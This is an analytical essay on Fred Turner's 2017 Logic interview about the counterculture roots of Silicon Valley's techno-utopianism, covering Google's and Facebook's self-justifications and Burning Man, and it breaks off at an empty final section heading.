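# Fred Turner's 2017 Logic interview "Don't Be Evil" on the politics of Silicon Valley

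## The interview and the history behind it

*Don't Be Evil* is an interview with Fred Turner, a historian of media at Stanford University, about the politics of Silicon Valley. The magazine Logic published it on 1 December 2017 in its third issue, "Justice", with the subtitle "Fred Turner on Utopias, Frontiers, and Brogrammers" (brogrammers are programmers who behave like college fraternity members). The interviewer began by asking where the technology industry got the idea that technology is always a force for good. Turner traced it to the communes of the 1960s, whose members hoped that the right tools would let them do without politics. By politics he means open negotiation, through institutions, over who gets which resources and who decides. He argued that companies such as Google and Facebook inherited that hope, and that it combines with an engineer's habit of judging a thing by whether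 it works to keep them from seeing their own power.

Logic was less than a year old. Its four editors, three of whom worked in technology, paid for it out of their savings, and according to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions about the Tech* (2017), the first issue had a print run of 500 copies. In their founding manifesto, Logic's *Disruption*, the editors called most writing about technology "shallow and pointless" and proposed to ask who finances and builds the tools, and whom they enrich or impoverish. The contents page of the third issue, Logic's *Justice*, included the questions of whose lives technology makes better or worse and what the industry means by slogans such as "Make the world a better place" and "Don't be evil", the Google motto that gave the interview its title. Turner discussed the people who make technology, while many of the other pieces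 dealt with people subjected to it, including defendants sentenced with the help of software, prisoners, and people under electronic monitoring.

### Turner's puzzle and his method

Turner worked as a journalist before he studied the history of technology. His Stanford University profile, *Fred Turner*, lists ten years of freelance work and five books. The first book, *Echoes of Combat* (1996), is about how Americans remember the Vietnam War, and he spent several years interviewing combat veterans for it. In a later podcast with Sun, *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, he recalled that the hippies he came across during that work had seemed hostile to both the army and technology. In 1996 he moved from Boston to California for a doctorate in communication and picked up Wired, the magazine of the early internet boom, in which former hippies were celebrating computers. He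 told Esquenazi (2013), in *The Importance of Intersections*, that this was shocking because in the Vietnam years the computer had stood for everything wrong with the American military state.

Turner's 2006 book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, which grew out of this puzzle, opens by contrasting two views of computers. In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley punched the word "STRIKE" into blank computer cards and hung them round their necks, because they feared that America's political leaders were treating them as data. Thirty years later, pundits expected computers to dissolve bureaucracies and make people whole. Turner grants that the technology had changed from room-sized calculators to small machines that could send messages, but he denies that this is enough to explain the change of meaning. A desktop computer can tie an employee more closely to the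 firm, and a home computer lets shops collect information about the household. Since nothing in the hardware requires it to flatten hierarchies, people had to connect computers with that hope, and the book is a history of those people.

Reading backwards from Wired led Turner to a circle of writers and entrepreneurs around Stewart Brand, a Stanford biology graduate and organiser of psychedelic events. In the Logic interview he said his rule was to take such people at their word. He illustrated it with his first news story, about a man who cheated widows out of their houses. Turner spent an afternoon with the man, who told him exactly how he did it. After the story ran, some readers wrote to congratulate Turner on exposing a crook, and the man's friends thanked him for showing what a fine businessman he was.

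The rule is much more helpful for questions about what people believe than for questions about what they do, and Turner seems aware of this. He thought that people at Facebook sincerely wanted a more connected world, but said he didn't know whether their practice matched their beliefs. The rule has also hurt his standing somewhat among colleagues on the academic left, some of whom thought the book too kind to Brand.

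### Two countercultures

Turner came to think that the counterculture was two movements. He told Sun that historians had described it to him as one, in which people marched against the war in the morning and took LSD at night. One of the two, the New Left, grew out of the civil rights struggle and the Berkeley protests. Its members organised, marched and built institutions to change politics, and were not much afraid of hierarchy. Turner named the other group the New Communalists. They had given up on politics and wanted to change consciousness first, by living together in small communities and using small-scale technologies. They counted stereos, strobe lights and LSD among these technologies, as well as axes and hoes.

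This rested on a diagnosis that Turner (2005), in *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy*, takes from Theodore Roszak, who popularized the word "counterculture." Roszak held that Cold War bureaucracy was rooted more in a detached, calculating state of mind than in any political structure. If he was right, winning an election would change little, and a group of friends who learned to think differently would already have begun the revolution. A founder of Drop City, an early commune in Colorado, reported with satisfaction that it had no political structure. In many communes, though, charismatic men soon took charge.

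Americans founded over six hundred communes in the two centuries before 1965, and between two thousand and six thousand in the next seven years. The number of people who took part in the movement is less certain. Turner told Sun that 750,000 to a million did so between 1966 and 1973, whereas his 2006 book says "tens of thousands" set out to establish communes between 1967 and 1970. The figures cover different periods and may count different things (founders, residents), but the gap is wide enough that neither should be relied on much.

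In the interview, Turner said that virtually all the communes had gone by 1973. In his 2005 article, he wrote that most had disappeared by the middle of the decade. The historians he cites there attribute this to the lack of leadership and formal structure in non-religious communes, the recession that began in 1973, and the American withdrawal from Vietnam that year. Some communes lasted longer. The Farm, in Tennessee, had about 1,500 members at its peak in the late 1970s and pooled its property until 1983, when it gave up the practice while heavily in debt.

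The two countercultures were also less separate than the interview suggests. In 2005 Turner called them "distinct, if sometimes overlapping". His favourite evidence for the distinction is that when he mentioned Brand to Todd Gitlin, a leader of Students for a Democratic Society, and then Gitlin to Brand, each man answered "Ugh, that guy." But this shows only that two prominent people disliked each other. *Living the Movement* (Slonecker, 2009) follows a group who moved from one counterculture to the other. They began at the Liberation News Service, the New Left's equivalent of the Associated Press, and went on to create a commune, Montague Farm. The distinction works better between two ideas of how a society changes than between two groups of people, since the same person could hold one idea in 1967 and the other in 1970.

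### From the communes to computers

The New Communalists got their ideas about technology largely from cybernetics, the study of control and communication that the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener developed out of wartime work on tracking aircraft. Wiener treated machines, organisms and societies alike as systems that keep themselves in order by passing information around. *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture* (Turner, 2006) describes the appeal of these ideas to a young man of the time. As a Stanford freshman in 1957, Brand wrote in his diary that he feared a Soviet invasion would make him a gear in a machine. He had a similar horror of American office life. In a biology class he encountered a view of nature in which order arises without anyone giving commands, and a few years later, on weekend leave from the army, he began spending time with New York artists who were taking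 the same ideas from Wiener's books. Because cybernetics came from weapons research, Turner in the interview called it a myth that the counterculture had nothing to do with the military-industrial complex. He thought this was true only of the New Left, not of the communes.

Buckminster Fuller, an architect and designer, described a role that fit the theory. He thought that industry concentrated resources and that a "comprehensive designer" would bring its products into people's lives and use them for individual growth. His geodesic dome followed that course, first housing military radar and later becoming the favourite dwelling of the communes.

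Brand put the idea into print in the Whole Earth Catalog. In the spring of 1968, his friends were leaving San Francisco to live on the land, and he had just inherited $100,000 in stock. He thought of the mail-order catalogue of L.L.Bean, the outdoor-clothing firm, and published the first edition of his own catalogue that year. It had 61 pages and listed 133 items, including a one-man sawmill and a $4,900 Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator. Brand or a reader reviewed each item, and the entry gave its price and where to get it, but Brand did not sell the items himself. Over four years the Catalog grew to more than 400 pages, sold over 1.5 million copies and won a National Book Award.

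Turner told Sun that he had counted the items in the Catalog and found that about 80 per cent were books, an odd selection for people who needed to farm. He concluded that the Catalog mainly offered readers a new way to picture themselves, as individuals with the whole world's information at hand. Brand wrote inside the cover, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it," and contrasted the "personal power" of his readers with the remote power of government and big business. Readers' letters and reviews also showed scattered communes where the others were, so the Catalog worked as a kind of network on paper.

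In the interview, Turner told the next part quickly. The communes failed, and many former members, who were still around the San Francisco Bay and needed work, took jobs in the technology industry growing up around them. Brand and his circle then began to reimagine computers as tools that would do what LSD and communal living had not. Turner's book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* gives a longer and less tidy sequence, which starts while people were still founding communes. The Catalog's offices in Menlo Park were within a few blocks of Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, where engineers with Defense Department money were building a system for sharing documents by screen, keyboard and mouse. Brand worked one of the cameras when Engelbart showed the system to three thousand computer engineers in December 1968. Engelbart visited communes and tried LSD. A little later Alan Kay, a designer at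 Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, stocked the centre's library by buying a copy of every book in the Catalog's shop. Hobbyists also took to the Catalog, including some who went on to start the Homebrew Computer Club, from which Apple came.

Brand drifted away from computers in the mid-1970s, towards space colonies among other things. He came back in the early 1980s, after the communes had collapsed, and declared computer engineers the true heirs of the movement. Only this last stage matches the interview, though the earlier ones still matter to the argument because they show engineers borrowing a sense of purpose from the counterculture before any commune-dweller needed a job from them. But in the book Turner calls it a myth, with "several grains of truth", that the hippies gave rise to the personal computer. The counterculture gave a meaning to technology that had largely come out of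 military research.

Turner says in the interview that Brand "actually calls computers 'the new LSD,'" but the phrase is probably Turner's own. In the book, a similar phrase appears as Turner's summary of what Brand implied in a magazine article. That article, *Spacewar* (Brand, 1972), was a Rolling Stone report on computer researchers and the game they played at night. Brand does make the comparison there, but more mildly. He opens by writing that computers are coming to the people and that this is good news, "maybe the best since psychedelics".

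The best-documented case for the claim about jobs is the WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), a discussion system that Brand and a business partner opened in 1985 and that users reached by telephone modem. Three of its early managers were veterans of The Farm. They avoided intervening in quarrels and, instead of making rules or rulings, gave users software to hide posts by people they disliked. Three managers at one small firm are weak evidence of a general migration from communes into the industry, but their example directly shows how a commune's habits could end up in the design of an online service.

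Members of the WELL also spread the romantic image of the 1990s internet as a frontier. Howard Rheingold, a journalist and enthusiastic member, subtitled his 1993 book on virtual communities *Homesteading on the Electronic Frontier*. Logic's interviewer asked Turner whether that frontier had since closed, as the physical American one did in 1890. Turner traced the metaphor to a more recent source, John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier", which replaced the open West with space, science and technology. He said the people who wrote about cyberspace in the 1990s were children of that period, and of a country that had suddenly become rich enough to send hippies across it in Volkswagen buses to make films. By 2017, he thought "surveillance and commerce" had closed the frontier and its language had disappeared from national politics. People in the industry still lived like settlers, taking small doses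 of LSD and forming new kinds of household, a way of life most visible at the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert.

### The mood of 2017

When the interview came out, faith in techno-utopianism, the belief that technology can deliver a new and better society, had weakened outside the industry. "Digital utopianism suddenly looks ridiculous," the editors wrote in Logic's *Flying Blind* (2017), the essay that opened the issue. They wrote that the change had happened within the past year, and that people talking about the internet now talked about Nazis, bots, trolls, fake news, and data mining.

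Turner placed the turning point earlier, with Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 leaked documents on mass surveillance by the American government. His evidence came from his own classroom. When he began teaching a course on digital media in 2003, students complained that he was too negative and ought to read Apple's website; more recently they had found him too positive. Stanford students are hardly representative of the public, and an impression formed over fifteen years does not point to one event. The two dates are compatible, though. Snowden's leak could have made people worry about surveillance, but it had no bearing on "fake news", the false stories that spread on social media and became a public issue around the 2016 presidential election.

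The interviewer raised sexual harassment, the subject of the industry's latest run of scandals. Turner replied that predation occurs in any profession where powerful men control access to lives that young women want. He thought one fantasy was particular to technology, in which men who have spent their careers making machines respond may imagine that a woman will respond in the same way, like a switch. He also suggested that Americans now use Silicon Valley to think about gender and sexuality, much as they once used Chicago to think about industry. He called this a "pocket theory", his name for a theory with no research behind it.

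## Turner's argument: how tools and engineering hide power

Turner's main argument in the interview is that people can hold a great deal of power without noticing it. He starts with the communes, saying that a group that does away with bureaucracy, hierarchy and politics also loses its means of bargaining openly over resources. Charisma, "cool" and unspoken understandings about who has power then determine how resources are divided. In the communes, this put charismatic men in charge, while women had the babies and put bleach in the water to keep people from getting sick. He said many communes were among the most authoritarian and racially segregated places he had ever looked at.

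Power still exists in a group without written rules, but it is harder to challenge. If a commune has a written work rota, a member who thinks it unfair can point to it and ask for a new one. If there is no rota, and one woman does all the washing because everybody expects her to, she has nothing to point to, and she may seem to be the one spoiling the harmony when she complains.

The example of the communes supports only the claim that abolishing formal power leaves informal power in place. It does not show that rules bring equality, since white men ran nearly all American companies and universities in the 1960s, and those institutions had plenty of rules.

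In a 2009 talk, Turner described something similar at Burning Man, according to the Virtualpolitik blog post *The Search Engine on the Other Side of Black Rock*. "Radical inclusion" was one of the festival's principles and nobody was barred by race. But he thought the crowd was mostly white, and that knowing what was cool helped decide who got what. Two audience members who had each gone to the festival for over a decade disagreed. One pointed to Burners without Borders, a group from the festival that had done charitable work in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

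Turner recognizes the communes' hope for a world without hierarchy or any need for politics in Google's and Facebook's claim that they make the world better by connecting people. In the rest of his argument, he explains why intelligent people inside those companies would keep believing it.

### What is good for Google

Turner had spent a lot of time inside Google about ten years before the interview, and he noticed a loop in how people there reasoned. They began with "Don't be evil" and asked what was good. They reasoned that information is good because it empowers people, and Google provides information, so what is good for Google is good for people, and vice versa. In the 2009 talk he had compared the motto to the idea that what is good for the world is good for General Motors.

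The loop does not work logically. If information is good and Google provides it, then Google does some good by providing it. It doesn't follow that everything that makes Google bigger, such as collecting information about its users, is good. That conclusion requires a further premise, that the company's interests never differ from the public's.

Google co-founder Larry Page came close to stating that premise in the company's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter* to investors. He argued that a healthy society needs free and unbiased access to good information, that Google therefore had a responsibility to the world, and that meeting it would "deliver increased value to our shareholders." He allowed for conflict between doing good and profit only in the short term, promising that Google would do good things "even if we forgo some short term gains."

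In the same letter, Page set out who would judge whether Google was meeting its responsibility. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would hold 37.6 per cent of the votes after the sale, and executives and directors as a group would hold 61.4 per cent. Page told new investors they would have little influence over strategy and presented this as a way to protect the company's duty to the public. Some people had raised privacy concerns about Gmail, he wrote, but "we believe Gmail protects a user's privacy."

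Schmidt had doubts about the motto at first. He told NPR that there was no book about evil except maybe the Bible, according to First Things' *Re-Enchanting Ethics* (2024). He later decided that the lack of a definition was useful, because any employee could object to a decision that felt wrong and stop it. This is a stronger check than most companies offer, but only Google employees could use it, and the loop is a habit of thought among those same employees.

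Turner thought engineers sincerely wished to save the world, but that this wish had become mixed with the wish to do well for the company, which he called "an old Protestant tradition." He later explained to the editor Nora Khan, in *Silicon Valley Thinks Politics Doesn't Exist*, that the Puritans took wealth as a sign of God's favour, and that engineers who leave politics behind and get rich are following the same pattern.

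### Does it work?

Logic's interviewer asked why technology companies were so reluctant to interfere with what people post. Turner granted that the hands-off attitude was profitable, but he thought it came from engineers' professional ethics. By those ethics, an engineer who makes a product that works has done the ethical thing, and other people can work out its social purpose. He quoted Tom Lehrer's song about the rocket designer Wernher von Braun, who sends the rockets up and says that where they come down is not his department. To Khan he gave the gentler example of an engineer who says that whether a bridge is good or bad is not his business, since "the bridge has to work." He blamed an education that leaves political questions to other departments, although he thought this was changing.

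This division of labour is fairly sensible for bridges. A city council decides whether it wants a bridge and where, inspectors check it, and courts deal with the damage if it falls. The engineer can concentrate on making it stand up because other people handle the rest. Software companies adopted the engineer's role, but for a service like Facebook hardly anyone was handling the rest. Turner doesn't put it this way, but this is probably the most charitable reading of his point, and it helps explain the remedy he proposes.

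Mark Zuckerberg described the ethic with pride in his letter to investors when Facebook went public (*Facebook IPO*, 2012). He wrote that hackers would rather build a prototype than spend days debating whether an idea is possible, and quoted a saying from the company's offices, "Code wins arguments." Facebook could test thousands of versions of itself at once. He wrote that the best idea should win, not the person best at lobbying for it.

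Turner added that engineers at such firms measure how well a system works by its profits, so a profitable system also looks ethically good. The letter supports this only in part. Zuckerberg expected a more open world to reward businesses for better products, but he described Facebook's own profits as a means to "build better services."

Turner therefore argues that engineers try to do politics by changing infrastructure. He compared them to an ancient Roman who hopes to improve public debate by giving the Forum seven entrances instead of six. Zuckerberg's letter is a clear example, because he proposed a tool where the New Left would have proposed an organisation. He hoped to "rewire" the way people spread information, and he expected governments to become more responsive to concerns that people raised directly "rather than through intermediaries controlled by a select few." He did not name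 the intermediaries, but political parties and newspapers seem to be among them.

Turner saw the limits of this way of thinking in how engineers approached news. He had spent time around Google engineers who worked on the company's early journalism projects. They could talk fluently about managing information, he said, but had no idea what news was about. In his 2009 talk, he had described how Google News began. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an engineer named Krishna Bharat wrote a script that found related articles and shared it on a company mailing list as a gift, and managers saw that it could become a product. Bharat treated the problem as one of finding and sorting articles, whereas an editor would also have asked which ones deserved readers' trust.

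### Keeping the public out of the story

Besides explaining why engineers don't see their own power, Turner gave two reasons why other people don't check it. The first is that utopian talk is useful in Washington. If the industry can persuade politicians that it is the home of the future and that its leaders see further than the politicians do, it can argue that nobody should regulate it. Turner called this "very tactical" and summed up the argument as "Why regulate the future?"

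He gave no example, but Napoli and Caplan (2016), in *When Media Companies Insist They're Not Media Companies and Why it Matters*, describe a closely related tactic. American regulators apply different rules to different kinds of business, so a company gains a lot if it can choose its own label. Uber called itself a technology company rather than a transport company. Google and Facebook denied being media companies, arguing that they produced no content of their own and that computer scientists ran them. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, was still making this case in autumn 2017, when she said, as quoted by Loyola University Chicago: "At our heart we're a tech company." Napoli and Caplan reply that cable and satellite companies also began by distributing other people's programmes, and regulators still treated them as media. Engineers also ran the first radio companies.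 Napoli and Caplan leave open whether the argument comes from ignorance of media history or from strategy.

Turner calls the utopian claim tactical and the people who make it sincere. Both can be true, even though they seem to conflict. A lobbyist may use a belief that an engineer really holds, and the engineer's sincerity makes that belief more useful to the lobbyist.

The other reason is the hero story. Turner said that the Silicon Valley Index, a regular survey of the region, showed a steadily liberal and Democratic population over about fifteen years. He thought the Valley's libertarian reputation came partly from real libertarians, such as the investor Peter Thiel, and partly from East Coast journalists who wanted to revive the American hero and found him in inventors like Steve Jobs. To make these inventors heroes, he said, the journalists had to cut them off from the context that produced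 them. Turner did not say exactly what this context was in the Logic interview, but a little later he said that federal money dominated the early industry and that virtually every chip in the 1970s went into a Polaris missile. (This is surely an exaggeration, since hobbyists were building computers in the same decade.) He had been more specific in a Harvard Business Review interview quoted in Technoccult (2014). There he said that people tell stories of hippies on the road but leave out Eisenhower's highway system because it is boring, and that stories about founders leave out "whole systems of support" in the same way.

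Turner called the myth a collaboration between the press and technology leaders, but the leaders may have contributed more than he implied. Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley's thing about Great Men* describes a canon of books that founders and investors read to learn how to achieve greatness, including a biography of Elon Musk and histories of Theodore Roosevelt and Robert Moses. People who read this way can see themselves as heroes without a journalist's help.

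### Facebook in 2017

Turner's remarks on Facebook bring these points together. Two days after the presidential election of November 2016, Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the vote, as Fortune (2016) reported. The accusation had grown by 1 November 2017, a month before the interview came out, when Facebook announced a quarterly profit of $4.71 billion, up 79 per cent. Its top lawyer had just spent two days answering questions in Congress about how accounts linked to Russia had manipulated the platform, according to CBS News' *Facebook Says Security Is "More Important Than Maximizing Our Profits"*.

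Turner said that engineers had been "a bit baffled" to hear that they were corrupting the public sphere, and his argument shows why they might be. They had built the system to connect people, and 1.37 billion people used it every day. It ran well and made a great deal of money, so by the standards they had learned, it was working. If success means that people share things, a false story that a million people pass on is a success. The engineers also thought of themselves as builders of infrastructure, while their critics judged them as media people. Turner gave them the benefit of the doubt and said that they were honestly applying the ethics they had, and were puzzled when those ethics failed.

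Some of what Zuckerberg said that autumn fits this. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook's Q3 earnings exceed expectations, but Russia issues may harm future profit* (2017) reports that he told analysts, "We built these tools to help people connect," and said the Russians had used them to undermine Facebook's values. On this view, the maker is responsible for the tool, but other people are responsible for how they use it. Unlike Lehrer's von Braun, though, Zuckerberg also said that protecting the community mattered more than profit. Marketing Dive reports that he promised to double the number of people working on safety and security to 20,000, add more security engineers, and use AI to detect bad content. These are serious measures, but they are all changes Facebook would make to its own system, and Facebook would decide whether they had worked.

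Other evidence makes it less likely that people at the company, at least those near the top, were simply baffled. Zuckerberg's "crazy idea" comment was a prepared talking point, according to BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg's "Dismissive" Election Comment Wasn't A Mistake*. Facebook's head of communications had used much the same line the day before at an event for public relations people, some of whom politely objected. This doesn't prove bad faith, since people also rehearse things they believe, but it shows that someone had expected the criticism.

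A Facebook memo that leaked in March 2018, after Turner's interview, is more telling. Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president, wrote to employees in June 2016 that connecting people might lead to a death through bullying or help terrorists coordinate an attack. In the text that Entrepreneur prints, he still called anything that connected more people "*de facto* good" and added that this was perhaps the one area where the metrics were accurate. After the leak, Zuckerberg said that he strongly disagreed with the memo, The Guardian (2018) reported. Bosworth's reasoning is the Google loop with connection in place of information. But he had listed the harms and decided that they did not count against the work, so he was not baffled by them.

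Many of his colleagues were angrier about the leak than about the memo. Raicu's *We Connect People* quotes one who wondered whether the company could "hire for integrity", meaning people who wouldn't leak. Turner may well be right that the ordinary engineers he met were sincerely confused, but he didn't name or quote any of them, and the documents that have come out since are mostly about executives.

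### As ordinary as tarmac

The interviewer asked whether anything in techno-utopianism was worth saving. Turner answered that the problem was the utopianism, not the technology, because a utopia promises a total solution to problems that really come piecemeal. He preferred optimism, which can be partial and leaves room for "distress and dismay" and for people who differ. He said Americans should see digital technologies as being "as ordinary as tarmac", like highways and hospitals, and should set up institutions to work out the equivalent of traffic laws for them.

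The history of infrastructure gives this some support. Jones (2017) writes in *Democracy = Infrastructure* that railways, power lines and roads all served the already powerful at first, and often strengthened their hold on markets and labour. He credits citizens who got involved, rather than the engineers' ingenuity, with spreading the benefits.

Turner did not say in 2017 what the new institutions would be or what laws they should write. He was a little more definite with Khan, saying that elected governments should regulate Facebook as they regulate car companies and architects. The obvious weakness in this comparison is that Facebook carries speech, so a rule about what people may post raises First Amendment questions that a speed limit does not. Napoli and Caplan recall that in the 1990s the Supreme Court struggled over whether the internet was more like a telephone, a newspaper or a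 television station, since American law treats each of these differently. Some rules for a social network, such as limits on what data it may keep, would avoid the First Amendment problem, but rules about false stories, people's concern in 2017, would raise it directly.

Turner closed by warning his own side, the left, that it had inherited from the counterculture the idea that "expression is action". He said the Tea Party, the conservative movement of the Obama years, came to power partly because it organised and built institutions. Turner wanted institutions that support "people not like us", and did not think better tools for self-expression would produce them.

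Turner later found a good illustration at Facebook's headquarters, in a poster of Dolores Huerta, who had organised farm workers into a union. Facebook had relentlessly resisted unions, he told Khan, so the poster worked only if nobody remembered what Huerta had done. Expression can still be a step towards organising, and a poster may be how someone first hears of a union, but Turner objects to people who stop at expression.

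### Designing a system and governing it

Turner seems to contradict himself. He makes fun of engineers for trying to do politics through infrastructure, but then says that infrastructure has political effects and that design is "absolutely critical". He noticed this and said he shouldn't have joked so much about the Forum, because its round shape encouraged one kind of debate. The Roman Forum was actually rectangular, but his other example holds up. An auditorium with a speaker on a stage produces a different discussion from a Quaker meeting, where everyone sits in a circle. The idea that design has political effects was not new. The political theorist Langdon Winner had raised it in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* One infrastructure researcher, in Velcro City's *Engineers try to do politics by changing infrastructure*, was relieved to hear a famous academic come round to the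 idea and wished him luck in persuading engineers.

Most of the contradiction goes away if one separates designing a system from governing it. An architect might add the seventh entrance because he thinks it would improve debate, or the citizens might vote for it after hearing from everyone who uses the other six. The building is the same either way, but in the second case the people who have to live with the entrance helped to choose it and can vote to wall it up again. Turner defines design as the process by which one group's politics become another group's constraints. If he is right, the engineers are correct that design matters, and this is why they shouldn't be the only ones to decide.

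Traffic laws govern how people drive, but many of a highway's political effects are settled earlier, when someone chooses the route. Turner told Khan that a road built only for cars is useful only to people who have a car. Public control would therefore have to reach the design stage, when the public knows least compared with the company's engineers.

Institutions are designed too. Turner told Khan that his idea of utopia was a hospital, where people in defined roles constantly check each other's work. Somebody planned the building and the roles, he said, "but the negotiation is constant." He therefore needs to distinguish arrangements that people can keep renegotiating from arrangements that they can't. A company that gave its users a real vote would pass that test, while a government agency that imposed a system without hearing from anyone would fail it.

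Turner also told Khan that software can influence people in a way that walls cannot. Someone who walks into a wall knows it is there and still wants the same things. An interface that nudges people may change what they want, and they can hardly bargain over a constraint they have not noticed. Such influence strengthens the case for public oversight but makes oversight harder to carry out.

By contrast, Mohorčich (2021) argues in *People die in six ways and each is politics* that people depend on infrastructure to stay alive, so those who want new political possibilities should put much of their effort into building alternative systems. The commune builders believed something similar. Turner would presumably answer that they built the alternative and then had no fair way of deciding who did the washing. That is a good answer to people who build instead of doing politics, but a weaker one to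 people who do both.

### What Turner saw and what he guessed

The parts of Turner's argument rest on very different amounts of evidence. The commune lesson comes from years of historical research. The Google loop is his summary of how people talked during his time inside the company. He was also studying Burning Man in that period, with about a hundred informants, some fifty of them interviewed at the festival. When a listener at the 2009 talk asked how typical Google was, Turner agreed that it was "not fair to let Google stand in" for the whole industry. In 2017 he again distinguished between companies, and called Apple's use of utopian ideas cynical. His points about regulation and the press are interpretations, and he offered almost no evidence for them in the interview.

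Turner's remarks on gender and sexuality are weaker still. He called only his comparison of Silicon Valley with Chicago a "pocket theory", but the label fits his suggestion about women and switches almost as well. He had heard men in the industry describe their excitement when a computer they had built first came on, and he guessed at a link to harassment, hedging with "may" and "maybe". His more general point about powerful gatekeepers would explain the scandals on its own. His argument about tools and politics doesn't depend on either idea.

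## Culture, money or conviction: rival explanations and the evidence

### Belief or business

A simpler explanation for Facebook's hands-off attitude is that it was profitable. Facebook is free to use and charges advertisers to reach its users, so it earns more when users stay longer and when it knows more about them. Removing posts costs money and annoys some users. On this view, a company with the same business would have behaved in much the same way without the influence of California's communes. Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard business scholar, calls this kind of business "surveillance capitalism", in which companies record what people do and use the data to predict and influence what they do next. The issue of Logic that carried Turner's interview also included a conversation between Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah T. Roberts about how Silicon Valley organises information to maximise profit.

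Turner knew this argument. In *Don't Be Evil* he called the attitude "rooted in engineering culture and rewarded by business." He allowed that there was "an element" of calculation in it but saw "something deeper going on." He mentioned profits, surveillance and commerce, but never advertising, which is how a company like Facebook turns surveillance into profit. Yet in *Burning Man at Google* (Turner, 2009), he had already pointed out that without other people's web pages Google would have "little for which to sell advertising."

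He filled the gap in an essay for Harper's, *Machine Politics* (Turner, 2019). He wrote that users of the WELL had listened to one another to find out what kind of people they were, whereas the big social networks use computers to extract patterns from what users say and sell user data "to advertisers and other media firms, in real time." That description is slightly loose, since Facebook mostly sells the chance to reach chosen users and keeps the data. He compared the companies to extraction industries, which have every reason to expand their territory and little reason to serve anyone but shareholders. He wanted antitrust law to apply to them as it had to Standard Oil, a more definite proposal than any he made in 2017.

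Turner still didn't think money was the whole explanation. Nathan Schneider, a professor at the University of Colorado, had asked why users shouldn't own social networks as cooperatives, given that member-owned cooperatives generate 11 per cent of the electricity sold in America. Turner called this a good question but thought ownership was only half the trouble. The other half was a political vision, which he now traced past the communes to the Second World War. In 1940 a group of intellectuals called the Committee for National Morale, including the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, began looking for a kind of propaganda that would not turn Americans into fascists. They distrusted radio and film, which sent one message to millions, and preferred museums, where people walk around and choose what to look at. After the war Mead and Bateson joined Norbert Wiener's discussions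 of cybernetics, and the counterculture got the idea from Wiener. Turner thought that by 2019 this faith in individual expression was helping authoritarians, who had learned to present themselves as authentic too.

In the essay, belief mainly serves to justify the business. People who think private systems are the best way to improve public life will see little wrong with a private company running the public square. This explains why the business met so little resistance, but Turner gave belief a larger role in 2017, when he treated it as the root of the conduct.

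By 2025 Turner was giving money more weight again. He told Sun that the rise of social media and surveillance capitalism between about 2006 and 2008 had really changed Silicon Valley. Executives, he said, took the large sums they were making as proof that they were right, and began to see regulators as obstacles. The date is rough, since Google was selling advertising well before 2006. But if it is roughly right, it counts against the cultural explanation, because the engineer's ethic and the communes' hopes were both decades old by then and can't account for the change alone. Turner illustrated the effect of money with the Google loop, a story he had told in 2017 as an example of sincere belief.

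Sun raised the industry's defence that nobody is forced to use Facebook, so if people choose it, it must be good for them. Turner answered that compulsion seldom involves someone standing over you with a whip. He said that a Stanford student doesn't have to use a dating app, but all the other students are on one, and that he would find it hard to work without email, though nobody makes him use it. He added that people choose from what they are shown. The advertisements of his youth showed slim white women, and by 25 or 30 he took that for the definition of beauty.

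The email example is the stronger argument. When a service is useful because everyone else is on it, each person may sensibly stay even if all of them would prefer to leave together, so their staying is weak evidence that they like it. The argument about advertisements is too broad, since it could discredit any taste, including those Turner approves of.

Sun also asked why he worried so much about dividing resources when companies could create more of everything. Turner said he was all for "wild abundance", but when there is a pie, some people try to eat more of it than others. Even the poor now live far better than people did in the Middle Ages, he said, but the people at the top still live entirely different lives. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks growth alone will settle questions of distribution, but it won't persuade someone who cares more about how well the poor live than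 about how far they are behind the rich.

In Ford Foundation reports from 1951 and 1952, Turner had found car executives saying that they did business for the good of America. He suggested, though he wasn't sure he believed it, that American business had lost that spirit. But Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg told their investors much the same thing as the car executives had said.

### The festival and the factory

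Turner's most detailed evidence that the counterculture still matters inside technology companies comes from Burning Man. In the interview, he compared the festival's role in the technology world to that of the Protestant church in a nineteenth-century factory town. In church on Sundays, the bosses sat at the front, the middle managers behind them and the workers at the back, so everyone rehearsed the factory's hierarchy. At Burning Man, engineers rehearse working in project teams, but they choose the team and own the result.

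The comparison goes back to Turner's 2009 article. For it, he read Burning Man's online archives, formally interviewed 25 long-time participants, and attended for four days in both 2006 and 2007, talking informally with perhaps fifty more people. He had been struck by the lobby of a Google building, which had photographs of desert sculptures instead of the blond wood of an older computer firm. Google's founders had put the festival's logo on their home page in 1999 to tell users that they and most of the staff would be away. They hired Eric Schmidt as chief executive in 2001 partly because he went to the festival too.

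Turner found that the festival resembled the engineers' jobs but gave them what the jobs only promised. For the 2006 festival, a group called the Mad Scientists, nearly all of them engineers, built a ring of lights in their leader's suburban house. They went almost $20,000 over budget and paid the difference themselves. Greg MacNicol, a computer animator, told Turner that building fireworks in the desert felt much like working on a film crew, except that he was in charge. Working at Disney had been "really grim." Turner concluded that the festival lets engineers feel that engineering can improve the world, and that they take this feeling back to work. They also made contacts there who might help with the next job. The festival also produced something for Google when volunteers worked with the company on a digital model of the festival city. One volunteer expected Google to get content "they'd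 never dream up in a thousand sushi power breakfasts."

The study explains well what the festival meant to engineers who loved it, but gives much weaker evidence of how many did. As Turner says, nobody had kept statistics on attendees' jobs, and he chose groups with strong links to Silicon Valley. He also did not compare attendees with Google engineers who stayed at home.

An economic historian could accept nearly all of the article's account, in which the economy changed first and the culture helped people to live with it. Turner begins with the labour market, where job security had been fading since the early 1980s. About 2.5 per cent of college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs in any given month. People who move that often need friends in other firms and some reason to care about their current project, and the festival supplied both.

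### Missiles, money and radicals

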